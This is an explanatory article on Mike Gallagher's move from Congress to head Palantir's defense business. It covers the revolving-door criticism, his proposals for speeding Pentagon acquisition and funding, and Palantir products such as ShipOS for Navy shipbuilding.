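# Mike Gallagher at Palantir: his case for AI in US defense

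## From the House China committee to Palantir

Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman from Wisconsin, heads the defense business of Palantir Technologies, a US company whose software combines an organization's data and applies AI to it for planning, logistics and military targeting. In Congress, he chaired the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) and became one of the best-known China hawks in Washington. He argues that the Pentagon buys new technology too slowly, that armed forces without advanced AI software are disarming themselves, and that competition with China leaves little time to fix either problem. His career and employer are relevant to weighing these arguments because Palantir makes money when the Pentagon acts on such advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

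Gallagher worked in military intelligence before entering politics. EXIM's *Mike Gallagher*, an undated biography from the US government's export credit agency, lists seven years of active duty in the Marine Corps as a counterintelligence and human intelligence officer, a job that involves running informants and guarding against enemy spies. He deployed twice to Al Anbar Province in western Iraq. He also spent three years in the wider US intelligence community, earned a doctorate in international relations at Georgetown University, and covered the Middle East for the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

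Gallagher served in the House from 2017 to 2024. When Republicans took the majority in January 2023, he became the first chairman of the Select Committee. In the same Congress, he chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technologies and innovation. The subcommittee post drew less attention but matters more to his later move to Palantir, because the subcommittee oversees Pentagon policy on the kind of product Palantir sells. He also introduced his best-known bill, which required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. Congress passed it in April 2024 as part of a foreign aid package.

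### The move and the job

By then he was leaving Congress. In February 2024 he had voted against impeaching Alejandro Mayorkas, the Homeland Security secretary, which infuriated part of his party. Days later he said he would not run again, and in March he announced that he would leave early. According to Breaking Defense's *Palantir taps former GOP Rep. Mike Gallagher as new defense business head*, Puck News and other outlets reported in March that he would join Palantir, he left Congress in April and started work in June, and the company confirmed the hire in August. He succeeded Doug Philippone, who had led the defense arm since 2008 and stayed on as an adviser.

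Gallagher works for Palantir full-time and reports to its chief executive, Alex Karp, according to Bloomberg (2024). They had met a few years earlier on a panel at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of officials and contractors. Palantir's announcement was a little more modest than the headlines. Defense Daily's *Palantir Hires Former Rep. Mike Gallagher For Defense Business* quotes the company as saying that he would "help lead" its defense business. Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* describes the work as finding contract opportunities and guiding research and development, and notes that he had never held a job in the defense industry.

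He set out his plans in the Nextgov interview *Mike Gallagher talks priorities as Palantir’s new defense business chief*. He wanted to build on TITAN, an Army ground station that collects sensor data for targeting. Palantir is its prime contractor, which holds the main contract and manages the other suppliers, and was the first software company to hold that position on a hardware program. He also wanted to bring tools like those of Maven, the Pentagon's AI program for analyzing intelligence, to all the combatant commands, which run US military operations around the world. Palantir had just won a $480 million contract for that kind of work. He saw room to grow in space and in the technology-sharing half of AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

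Gallagher described the job as a way to continue "the mission of defending the country, of preventing World War III", and said he did not think he was overstating the stakes. He says China leads an "axis of chaos" with Iran and Russia, and he compares an army without what he calls algorithmic warfare systems to one using conventional weapons against tactical nuclear ones. He also chose Palantir because of how he saw the company. His time on the Select Committee had left him with a low opinion of American business, and he thought most companies were too ready to give in to Beijing but considered Palantir an exception.

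Gallagher is also a distinguished fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and contributes opinion pieces to the *Wall Street Journal*. He therefore writes about Pentagon reform as both a policy scholar and a vendor. The EXIM biography gives his Palantir title in the present tense, and no public report of a departure or a successor had surfaced by early December 2026. He very probably still holds the post, though a dated confirmation from late 2026 would be better evidence.

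### What Palantir sells, and to whom

Palantir started in 2003 with counterterrorism software for US intelligence agencies. Its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, describes four main products. Gotham, the closest to the battlefield, merges data from many sensors and sources into one picture in near real time and passes analysts' findings to the people who plan and carry out missions. Foundry does comparable work for an organization as a whole. AIP, which Palantir began to deploy in 2023, connects large language models to a customer's data so that the customer can build AI agents and automations. Apollo delivers updates to the other three wherever they run.

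A layer that Palantir calls the Ontology connects its products. It maps raw data onto the things the data describe and the actions a user can take. For example, a row in a maintenance database becomes a particular truck with a location, a fault and an order that a user may give about it. Other companies supply the language models and Palantir supplies the software around them, so it benefits from better models without training them. The claims about speed and reliability in the annual report are Palantir's own.

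Palantir's latest revenue figures cover the third quarter of 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reported the two large US lines in the table below. The two smaller lines were calculated by subtracting the US figures from the totals in *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026), an account of the results by the Chinese financial portal 金融界.

| Customers | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Share of total |
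| --- | --- | --- |
| US government | $953 million | 41% |
| Other governments | about $192 million | 8% |
| US companies | $984 million | 43% |
| Other companies | about $184 million | 8% |

Sales to US companies passed sales to the US government for the first time that quarter, but Washington's share of Palantir's revenue was about the same as a year earlier. US government revenue had risen 96%, the same rate as the company's total revenue. The share from all governments together fell from roughly 54% (calculated from the growth rates) to just under half, because governments outside the United States increased their spending much more slowly. Palantir's government business is far larger than when Gallagher joined. The company took in $1.2 billion from government contracts in all of 2023, and the US government alone now pays about four-fifths of that amount in three months.

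None of these figures is for defense alone. Nextgov and Bloomberg both reported in 2024 that defense made up most of Palantir's government business. If that is still true, Gallagher's division brings in at least a quarter of the company's revenue, and possibly much more.

### How the Pentagon normally buys

The Pentagon's ordinary buying process is long, often taking a decade or more for a major weapon. A military service first identifies something it lacks and writes a requirement, which states what the new equipment must do and which senior officials have to approve. The service then has to fit the program into its budget. Planners start on each year's budget about two years ahead, within a five-year spending plan. Congress votes the money one year at a time, in separate accounts for research, procurement and operations. Only then can a program office invite bids under the federal contracting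 rules, compare them and sign a contract, which a losing bidder may challenge. The contractor develops the product and tests it with the program office, and then independent testers try it with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. If it passes, the service moves to full production and delivers the equipment to units, along with training and spare parts.

A small company can build a working prototype in a fraction of that time, then run out of cash while it waits for a budget line. People in the industry call this gap the valley of death. Gallagher credits Palantir with opening a path across it over two decades, and he has proposals for narrowing it. Palantir similarly says in its annual report that its software can be ready in days, while a customer's own development may take months or years. The company also lists its expectations about the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act among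 the matters that bear on its growth. That 1994 law steers agencies toward commercial products where suitable ones exist.

Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported that the Pentagon gave Palantir up to $244 million of work without competing bids in August 2026. Officials had also circulated a memo that directed agencies to find uses for the company's software, although procurement normally starts with a need and then looks for a product. The memo did not address the justifications that the rules require for single-source awards. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, traced such guidance to Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, and found that officials would not answer many of the questions it raised.

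### The revolving-door charge

Critics see Gallagher's move as an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies that sell to it. The sharpest criticism is in a Common Dreams opinion article from before the 2024 election, *Palantir’s Latest Hire Is a Particularly Egregious Turn of the Revolving Door*. Its statistics are about the revolving door in general. The author's own study found that four in five of the three- and four-star generals who had left service in the previous five years went into the arms sector, and Senator Elizabeth Warren's office counted at least 700 former senior officials working for the top 20 weapons contractors in 2023.

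The critic's case against Gallagher in particular is about policy. An ordinary ex-official helps a company win a contract, the critic argues, whereas Palantir wants to shape the national security strategy that decides which technologies the country buys for a generation, and a former chairman of the Select Committee suits that purpose. The critic cites a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Gallagher and Matthew Pottinger, a former White House official, urged the United States to win its competition with China rather than manage it, and called for defense spending of up to 5% of national output. The critic puts that at more than $1.2 trillion a year and complains that the essay doesn't indicate how the Pentagon would spend it.

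The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project found in *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) that Palantir had hired more veterans of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress than the press had reported. The group also found that staff regularly moved between Palantir and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use. In one quarter Palantir outspent Northrop Grumman, one of the largest weapons makers, on lobbying. It also set up a foundation that publishes papers and holds conferences on defense policy. President Trump hired a former Palantir intelligence chief as federal chief information officer, and in November 2026 nominated the company's security chief, Michael LoSapio, to run the US cybersecurity agency, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*.

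The watchdog's evidence about Gallagher himself is weaker. It says he "wasted little time in seeking inroads" with Pete Hegseth, citing the fact that he called Hegseth a patriot the day after Trump announced Hegseth's nomination as defense secretary. The researchers are inferring his motive, though the inference is plausible because Hegseth was about to become his customer.

The Common Dreams article says Gallagher promised to use his government connections to help military technology firms thrive. In the Nextgov interview, he said he hoped to "leverage the network that I built for a decade" at Palantir, but he was answering a question about how he would engage startups, investors and companies new to defense. He built that network as a legislator on the Armed Services Committee, so it surely includes officials, though he was not announcing a plan to lobby them. The Common Dreams article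 does not accuse him of breaking any rule or name any contract that he won for Palantir through his old position.

The rules on moving from Congress to a private employer are loose. Federal law bars a former House member from lobbying members or staff of Congress on behalf of a client or employer for one year after leaving office, which for Gallagher meant until April 2025. The ban does not cover the executive branch, so he could sell to the Pentagon from his first day at Palantir. It also does not stop a former member from advising new colleagues on whom to approach and what to say. Before leaving, a member who negotiates for a private job must, under House rules, notify the Ethics Committee within three business days and step aside from matters that pose a conflict. The notice becomes public only if the member does step aside, so outsiders usually cannot tell when such talks began. In Gallagher's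 case, the press reported the move in March 2024, while he was still a committee chairman.

Palantir did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project, and neither the company nor Gallagher seems to have answered the revolving-door charge directly. His reply has to be inferred from what he said when he took the job. He presented it as continued service and argued that Palantir's growth also helps its competitors, because each software company that survives the valley of death weakens the hold of the "four or five status-quo-minded" prime contractors. That argument was easier to believe when Palantir was an outsider than it is now that a Pentagon memo urges agencies to use its products.

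Gallagher's critics partly supply a better defense of him. The Common Dreams article notes how closely his record in Congress matched the views of his new employer. If that is right, Palantir did not buy his opinions on China, because he already held them. But the job gives him less incentive to revise them. A think-tank scholar who concluded that the Pentagon had bought enough AI software could publish that finding, while the head of Palantir's defense business could not easily do the same.

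### Congress after the 2026 election

The Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, and from January Palantir will face a less friendly Congress than it has so far under Trump. Much of the existing criticism concerns domestic surveillance. In a June letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2025), Democratic lawmakers warned that a government-wide database of taxpayer records might violate the tax code's privacy provisions. More than 30 House members have since demanded answers about Palantir's surveillance tools in deportation operations, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Reject Palantir Donations, Citing Surveillance* (2026) reported in April that some Democrats had returned or redirected campaign money linked to the company.

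Palantir began to prepare well before the vote. In *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree*, Shaw (2026) reported in June that the company had hired Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator, and a former chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. A partner at Ferox Strategies, another of its lobbying firms, told the news outlet NOTUS that the Washington narrative about Palantir was "not accurate" and that people had been reading half the story. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians and connected it to the challenge of a divided Washington.

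Gallagher's side of the company has drawn less of this criticism so far. The August memo could change that, since awards without competition are a natural subject for an oversight hearing under either party. Gallagher would be useful to send to Congress. He has described the Select Committee as the most bipartisan committee of its Congress, he knows many of the members who would question the company, and his one-year ban on lobbying them ended long ago.

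## How he would change the way the Pentagon buys

Gallagher set out his plan for the Pentagon in a *Wall Street Journal* article addressed to the next defense secretary, published in November 2024, just after Donald Trump won a second term. About a week later, he expanded on it at a Hudson Institute event with Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser. Many of the ideas are old, and he credits several to other people, but he attached a deadline that makes them urgent.

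### Two years to prevent a war

In *Pentagon Has Two Years to Prevent World War III*, Gallagher starts from Xi Jinping's order that the Chinese military be ready to seize Taiwan by 2027. If China keeps to that timetable, he reasons, the new secretary has two years to make an invasion look too risky. In the transcript of the Hudson Institute event *Big Ideas for America's New National Security Team* (2024), he judges every proposal by that deadline: if a change does not make US forces more lethal within two years, "in some ways it doesn't count" toward preventing a world war.

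William Burns, then the CIA director, pointed out publicly in 2023 that an order to be ready is not a decision to invade. Gallagher allows for this, writing that Xi's choice may depend on what the defense secretary does. The two years were therefore a deadline for American preparation, and their end in November 2026 without a war over Taiwan is little evidence of whether he was right. He still treated 2027 as the year of danger in a December 2025 interview, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher* (2025). He set no new deadline in his part of Gallagher and Schadlow's *Getting Creative About the Munitions Crisis*, a pair of short pieces from late summer 2026.

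Gallagher concludes that a defense secretary can push through one priority, or at most three, and only with the president's backing and daily attention. He bases this on the biographies of Robert Gates and Melvin Laird, two of the few secretaries he considers at least somewhat successful reformers. His own three priorities were to repair the shipbuilding industry, restock munitions and find the money for both. He borrows the reasoning from Marine Corps doctrine, in which a commander concentrates resources on the main effort. The armed services talk this way about fighting, he says, but spread their money thinly when they buy.

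He did not keep to three himself. In the article, which CDR Salamander's *How to Get the Navy's Groove Back* excerpts at length, he also asks the secretary to rescue AUKUS, set up a new Navy office for urgent technology and fire officials who cannot work at a wartime pace. In Axios' *Palantir defense head rejects complacency in AI race with China* (2024), Gallagher said he feared cultural and political disputes would crowd out modernization, yet his own list of cuts included the Pentagon's diversity offices.

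### Where the money would come from

Gallagher favors a large increase in defense spending, but in 2024 he assumed that none was coming and looked for money inside the Pentagon. He wanted fewer civilian employees, pointing out that the acquisition workforce alone is bigger than the Marine Corps. He also wanted fewer generals, admirals and headquarters staff, and he would sell property with no military use, such as golf courses and hotels. He wanted to revive a 2015 study by the Defense Business Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on management, which outlined savings of $125 billion over five years.

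Staff cuts and property sales fit badly with a two-year test because they take time to yield money. Cutting the people who write contracts is also risky, because a smaller staff buys faster only if its procedures are cut too. Schadlow similarly warned at the event that cutting is not the same as shaping outcomes.

His most developed idea is to reuse money that expires. Congress puts a time limit on most defense funds, one year for pay and operations and longer for research and procurement. After that, the Pentagon cannot sign new contracts with the money, but it has five more years to pay bills on old ones. Whatever remains then goes back to the Treasury. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official whom Gallagher credits with the idea, and Charles Rahr explained the problem in The Hill's *In this dangerous world, why are we pulling back funds* (2023). They pointed out that the health and veterans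 departments may move such leftovers into funds for buildings and computer systems, while the Pentagon has no equivalent.

Gallagher's FIRES Act, which he introduced in 2023, would have created one. The bill would move lapsing money into a new account and keep it available for another ten years, for munitions, shipbuilding and infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific. According to a press release distributed by PublicNow (2024), Gallagher used a March 2024 hearing to confront Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the region and was $11 billion short of what he had asked for. Gallagher told him that the Pentagon had lost exactly that much in lapsed funds the year before, and complained that the department was working against the bill. He puts the loss over a decade at $125 billion. (The 2015 study happens to give the same figure for savings, but the two sums have nothing to do with each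 other.)

In his 2026 piece, Gallagher says the bill would make the country safer "without budgeting another dime of taxpayer dollars". That is true only in that Congress would not have to vote new money. A lapsed appropriation is unused permission to spend, not cash held at the Treasury. If the Pentagon uses that permission, federal spending rises, and so does borrowing unless Congress saves elsewhere. The FIRES Act is better understood as a modest increase in defense spending, about $11 billion a year, that avoids the annual budget fight.

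The bill also doesn't address the cause of the problem, which Greenwalt and Rahr say is slow contracting and late budgets. They wrote that the Army took an average of seven to 20 months to award a contract worth $1 million to $10 million, and up to two years to award a larger one. Congress starts most years with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely holds spending to the previous year's level and prevents most new programs from starting.

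Gallagher's answer to the budget problem is the least likely of his proposals to happen. One set of congressional committees now authorizes programs and another provides the money. He would merge the two jobs and let each member sit on only one committee, so that members had a reason to master its subject. He acknowledges that earlier attempts at such a reform failed. Of his proposals, this one best fits *DOGE Can Rediscover the Power of Congress*, in which he complains that lawmakers have surrendered their authority over spending. The FIRES Act would slightly loosen congressional control by giving the secretary a flexible fund, although Congress would define the fund's purpose.

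### Powers the Pentagon already has

Gallagher, Sankar and Schadlow all think the Pentagon underuses the legal powers it already has. The main example is other transaction authority. An ordinary contract must follow federal contracting rules, including detailed requirements on accounting, intellectual property and competition. Under other transaction authority, the Pentagon and the company negotiate most of those terms themselves. The Pentagon uses such agreements mainly for prototypes, usually with a company that does little traditional defense work or when private money covers part of the cost. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, officials can move to production without another competition. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in defense startups, cites the government's use of these agreements with SpaceX after the Space Shuttle retired and to develop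 a COVID vaccine.

To get officials to use such powers, Gallagher proposed that Congress hold a "quarterly thunderdome", an idea he attributes to Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. Lawmakers would summon service leaders and program managers and ask how often they had used each authority. Gallagher also mentioned special hiring powers, joking that they could be used to make Sankar a colonel. The Army Reserve commissioned Sankar as a lieutenant colonel in June 2025. Schadlow went further and suggested testing acquisition staff on the authorities and promoting those who use them.

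A regular hearing would take little effort and might embarrass some officials into trying something new. But Congress couldn't tell from how often officials used flexible contracts whether they had bought anything good with them. If their careers depended on the count, officials would use these contracts where they didn't belong. Lawmakers would need to ask what each contract delivered, and when.

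### Innovation, startups and Sankar's theses

Gallagher argued for commercial technology before he joined Palantir. The Professional Services Council's *Rep. Gallagher Article* (2022) summarizes a piece from his time in Congress, in which he said that the Pentagon habitually underinvests in commercial technology and relies too much on what it develops with traditional contractors. In *The Pentagon Can't Wait to Innovate* (July 2024), Gallagher and Leon Panetta, a Democratic former defense secretary, accept that the United States is unlikely to match its enemies in volume of production. They say "That's OK" because its advantage lies in innovation. They want the Pentagon to prioritize adopting new technology quickly, especially from commercial companies.

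In *Innovation vs. Industrial Policy*, the economics columnist Veronique de Rugy (2024) welcomed the article as a case against industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. Gallagher did not hold that position for long. Four months later he wanted several types of missile produced as fast as possible. According to *Reagan Recap*, a newsletter's account of the December 2025 Reagan National Defense Forum, he was by then recommending the Pentagon's agreement with MP Materials, a rare-earths company, as a model for other industries. In that deal the government guaranteed demand to attract private investment, which is industrial policy by most definitions. The later position seems better, because software can't replace missiles once a navy has fired them all.

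His proposals for startups are more modest. In Bloomberg's *Palantir's Mike Gallagher Says Tech Startups Are Key to DoD Overhaul*, a December 2024 interview, he complained that the Pentagon gives newcomers "participation trophies", meaning contracts too small to build a business on. He was recruiting startups for FedStart, a Palantir program that had about 15 announced members at the time. Startups pay a fee to run their software on Palantir's infrastructure, which already meets federal security rules, and so avoid much of the work of getting approval from each agency. This solves a real problem, but it also makes Palantir's possible competitors dependent on its infrastructure. Gallagher argued that more companies on the same side would have more influence and a better chance of winning reform.

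People often confuse Gallagher's program with *The Defense Reformation*, 18 theses that Sankar published in October 2024. The Washington Examiner column *The Pentagon's acquisition process is broken* (2025), for example, moves from Gallagher's two-year warning to Sankar's remedies. Gallagher endorses the theses and jokingly calls himself Sankar's "hype man", but their diagnoses differ. Sankar blames monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He says the Pentagon's habits pushed ordinary companies out of defense work after the Cold War, and that defense specialists' share of spending on major weapons rose from 6% to 86%. He traces the change to a 1993 dinner at the Pentagon that set off a wave of mergers. By his count, the mergers reduced 51 prime contractors to five, though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) puts the starting number at more than 75 firms.

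Sankar's main remedy is competition inside the government. In Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change*, he recalls that the Navy once ran four competing programs for submarine-launched missiles, and says the rivalry made the work cheaper and faster. He also wants the Pentagon to describe its problems and let companies propose solutions, rather than write requirements. Gallagher says that while in Congress he "stole" Sankar's idea of giving each competing company its own government program manager, who would then want that company's product to win.

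Gallagher and Sankar don't agree on everything. For warships, Gallagher wants a single board whose chairman can settle all the requirements, but Sankar compares single, unified efforts like that to communism. Gallagher's approach makes more sense for a ship, which needs one workable design, and Sankar's for software, where duplicating an effort costs little.

### What the Pentagon did

Hegseth announced his Acquisition Transformation Strategy in November 2025, halfway through Gallagher's two years. Axios' *Future of Defense* (2025) reported that he promised bigger and longer contracts, a preference for commercial products over custom ones, and changes to discourage frivolous protests by losing bidders. He also replaced program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible for a group of related programs. According to Wicker in *The Pentagon needs major reform.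 Now is our chance*, a program manager under the old system chose what to buy, then lost control to contracting officers in a separate chain of command, who could take 18 months. The new executives were to serve at least four years. Sankar welcomed that change in Hudson Institute's *War Footing* but noted that the hard work of execution remained.

Gallagher's own proposals have had mixed success.

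| Gallagher's proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cut civilian staff, senior officers and diversity offices | Under way since 2025 |
| Sell golf courses and other surplus property | No large sale reported |
| Reuse expired funds | Not law; he was still asking for it in late summer |
| Raise munitions production | Long-term deals signed, with much of the money uncertain |
| Use commercial products and flexible contracts | Official policy |
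| Question officials every quarter on unused powers | No sign of adoption |
| Give competing companies their own program managers | No sign of general adoption |
| Merge the authorizing and spending committees | Not adopted |

Much still depends on Congress, including munitions purchases. Gallagher praises Deputy Secretary Feinberg's plan to buy munitions several years at a time. But the Pentagon put more than $43.4 billion of the money into a separate party-line bill, which House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated", according to NOTUS's *Trump Wants to Scale Up Munitions Production*. Gallagher also wrongly assumed there would be no defense buildup. Golf courses and lapsed funds hardly matter next to what the administration requested for 2027. Its regular request was $1.15 trillion, more than any Cold War defense budget after inflation, and it asked for another $350 billion, according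 to Brookings' *A better way to spend $350 billion at the Pentagon*.

Large contractors have done well from the longer contracts. Newsroom America lists a ten-year agreement of October 2026 for at least 850 F-35 aircraft, with Lockheed Martin putting $7 billion of its own money into the program. Newcomers have benefited less. The Pentagon uses commercial solutions openings partly to attract new suppliers. In this simplified procedure, it posts a problem and companies offer products. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) found that Palantir won $27 million this way in fiscal 2025, or 40% of the unclassified total. That total was therefore below $70 million, a tiny amount for the Pentagon.

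In December 2025 Gallagher said that the next six months of awards would show whether reform was real. Assessments since then have been lukewarm. Doug Philippone, his predecessor at Palantir, said in the Reagan Foundation's *NSIB 2026 Panel Summaries* (2026) that the government had become a better customer but was still slow to execute. Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of more than 300 organizations working under an other transaction agreement, described progress in "fits and starts" at the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He said a new government AI cybersecurity filter was deleting attachments from officials' emails to him.

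The new structure exists. In July, for instance, the Army moved its autonomy office under one of the portfolio executives, according to Smith (2026) in *Army Realigns Autonomy Office in Acquisition Reshuffle*. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 3, 2026) that the services' reforms of requirements and portfolio management risk missing their goals. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) addresses the Pentagon's long record of outlasting reformers.

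None of this shows that Hegseth acted on Gallagher's advice. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, had put portfolio executives into a defense bill. Sankar congratulated Wicker on an earlier report and bill on the same subject in *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2025). Gallagher took his best ideas from Greenwalt, Thornberry and Sankar, and Hegseth's staff could have drawn on the same sources.

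### Speed, prices and testing

Critics argue that the rules Gallagher and his allies want to cut also protect taxpayers and soldiers. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* links calls for speed from Sankar, Hegseth and others to a budget that grew by more than 13% to $1 trillion in 2026. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill objected that the defense policy bill of 2025 would weaken cost disclosure and testing requirements.

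When there is no competition for a contract, the Pentagon can normally require the company to certify what its product costs to make, so that officials can judge the price. Commercial products are exempt, on the theory that the market has already set a fair price. The more purchases count as commercial, the fewer come with cost data. The final law also raised the contract value above which companies must certify their costs, and in August 2026 the Pentagon asked industry how to streamline its accounting and audit requirements further, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms*.

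Sankar replies that the traditional system rewards waste. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays a company's expenses and adds a fee, so the company gains little by becoming more efficient. He says such contracts make the country "dumber, poorer, and slower". A fixed price for a finished product gives the company a reason to cut costs, and the buyer has less need to inspect its books. This is a good argument where several sellers compete or where private customers pay a similar price, and Palantir has many private customers. But it is weak for awards like the no-bid work that Wakeman reported in August 2026, where officials had no rival offer for comparison.

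The dispute over testing is harder to settle. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the last two directors of the Pentagon's independent testing office, say Hegseth cut the office's resources by 80%. They fear that systems that work on their own will fail when used together, such as when a drone can't connect through a particular network under jamming. They also fear that a polished demonstration will hide a flaw until combat. AI adds to the problem because it can give wrong answers confidently and behave differently as the data change. They argue that less testing can even slow adoption, since commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know.

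The reformers answer that the best way to test software is to put it into use early and correct it often. Sankar told Defense One that yesterday's plan is always wrong today, so the question is whether a program can fix its errors daily or has to let them build up over a five-year budget plan. At the Hudson event, he added that rules written to prevent every bad outcome also prevent the exceptional ones. In its annual review of weapons programs, GAO blamed delays on immature technologies, as Bennet (2026) reported in *GAO Report*. Both sides can use this finding, since it is a reason to find out early what works and also a reason not to commit to a product based on a sales pitch.

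Schmidt and Guertin accept much of the reformers' case. They favor continuous testing and would let frontline units try out small updates, as long as the trials are controlled and reversible and proven systems stay in service alongside the new ones. Their main disagreement with the reformers is over who should judge whether the tools work. If a planning tool crashes in an exercise, the vendor will hear about it from annoyed users within hours, but users of a targeting tool that is wrong one time in 50 may never learn which answer was wrong. Finding that kind of error takes people who know the right answers, have time to check and don't work for the vendor or the program office, and the Pentagon has been cutting such staff.

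## What he wants AI to do for the armed forces

Much of what Gallagher says about military AI concerns office work. In Arm's podcast *Tech Unheard Episode 2*, from his second month at Palantir in 2024, he proposed automating the military's "tail", the offices and services that support the troops, and using the savings to strengthen the "tooth", the fighters and their weapons. His example was a Marine Corps program to modernize barracks, where he thought Palantir could apply what it had learned from construction companies. He made a similar case at an Axios event that November.

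The idea partly reflects his own experience. As an intelligence officer in Iraq, he wrote up what his sources told him, plotted some of it on a map and presented it on PowerPoint slides. He says one person using Palantir's software can do in a few minutes what used to take hundreds of people and thousands of hours.

Some of this is surely right, but time saved doesn't automatically become money for weapons. If software halves an office's work and everyone keeps their job, the Pentagon gets more or better paperwork for the same pay. The Pentagon saves money only if it employs fewer people or hires fewer contractors. Even then, salaries and missiles come from separate accounts, so Congress has to agree to any large transfer between them. Gallagher does want a smaller civilian workforce, so his position is consistent, but the savings would come from the job cuts, which the software would make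 easier to bear.

Gallagher said on the podcast that the Pentagon spent about 0.2% of its budget on AI. He wanted it to spend 1%, or $8.42 billion, to buy the most advanced software from commercial providers. Palantir is one of the companies most likely to benefit from such an increase.

### Why the Navy has too few ships

Gallagher's most developed example is shipbuilding. At the Hudson Institute in 2024, he complained that the Navy draws up a ship's technical specifications separately from some of its other requirements, so the two may conflict. Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees ship design and construction, can then change the requirements at the last moment. Late changes are expensive because a ship's parts depend on one another. A more powerful radar, for example, may need extra electricity and cooling, and workers may have to reopen finished compartments.

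The Constellation-class frigate program supports his diagnosis. The Navy chose an existing Italian design to save time, altered most of it, fell years behind schedule, and in November 2025 canceled all but the first two ships.

He measures the damage against a law from his first term in Congress that set a goal of 355 ships as soon as practicable. The fleet has shrunk instead. According to TBPN Digest's summary of his December 2025 interview, it was due to bottom out at 279 ships in 2027, the year he calls dangerous in his warnings about Taiwan. The summary attributes the decline to stopgap budgets, the priority given to ground forces after the September 11 attacks, and cost overruns on carriers, submarines and frigates. Software can't do much about the first two causes. It could help the Navy see sooner what a late design change would cost, but someone would still have to refuse the change.

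### What ShipOS does

On December 9, 2025, the Navy announced it would put $448 million into ShipOS, a version of Palantir's software for shipyards and their suppliers. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy bets on Palantir ShipOS to unclog submarine and destroyer production* describes the sum as a ceiling, so Palantir may receive less. The Navy made the announcement at the first industry day of its new Rapid Capabilities Office. Gallagher had asked for this kind of office for urgent technology a year earlier.

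ShipOS takes in records that shipyards and suppliers already keep. According to the US Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025), these come from older databases, operational sources and enterprise resource planning systems, which companies use to track orders, stock and work. The software combines the records to find bottlenecks, speed up engineering work and warn of problems ahead. Managers at the yards and suppliers, along with the Navy's program managers, see the results and decide what to do.

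Suppose a supplier reports that a valve will be six weeks late. A planner who relies on spreadsheets may not find out until the pipefitters are waiting for it. With connected records, the software can trace which jobs need the valve, which can wait and whether another yard has a spare. The planner can then move the pipefitters to other work or ask to borrow the part. Gallagher says public shipyards now lack reliable data for basic decisions about whether to buy or wait. Palantir is drawing on its work with HD Hyundai, a Korean company that builds about 17% of the world's shipping by tonnage.

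The Navy is starting with submarines. Bloomberg's *US Navy Turns to Palantir in Push to Speed Shipbuilding* (2025) notes that both of its current submarine programs have had cost overruns. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that Gallagher told reporters the initial contract lasts two years and aims to reach 100 suppliers. "We have to prove the value," he said, and he expects the companies to take over the running costs after that. Officials said that payments to Palantir would depend heavily on results, such as cutting the delivery time of one valve from 12 months to 10.

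These terms are better than those of the no-bid awards of August 2026, because Palantir bears part of the risk and shipbuilders that find the product useless can stop paying for it. It will be hard to tell what caused any improvement, since the Navy is also giving suppliers money for machines and training. A valve might arrive two months sooner for reasons that have little to do with Palantir.

### What the pilot figures measure

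The published results come from trials held before the contract. The Maritime Executive reported that BlueForge Alliance funded early trials, under the name "Warp Speed for Warships", at Electric Boat and Newport News, the two private yards that build nuclear submarines.

| Task | Before | After | Who gave the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submarine schedule planning at Electric Boat | 160 hours | under 10 minutes | Navy and Gallagher |
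| Material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard | weeks | under an hour | Navy |
| Processing one supplier's bills of materials, the lists of parts that go into a product | 200 hours | 12 seconds | Gallagher's interview only |

The Navy's announcement supports the first of Gallagher's two figures but does not mention the second, so the second depends on a summary of an interview with Gallagher, whose company sells the product. The announcement doesn't explain how the savings were measured, or whether the time after the change includes checking the software's answer. The Portsmouth figure also seems to measure something different from the other figure. Its "weeks" probably refer to the total time a review took, including waiting in a queue, rather than hours of work.

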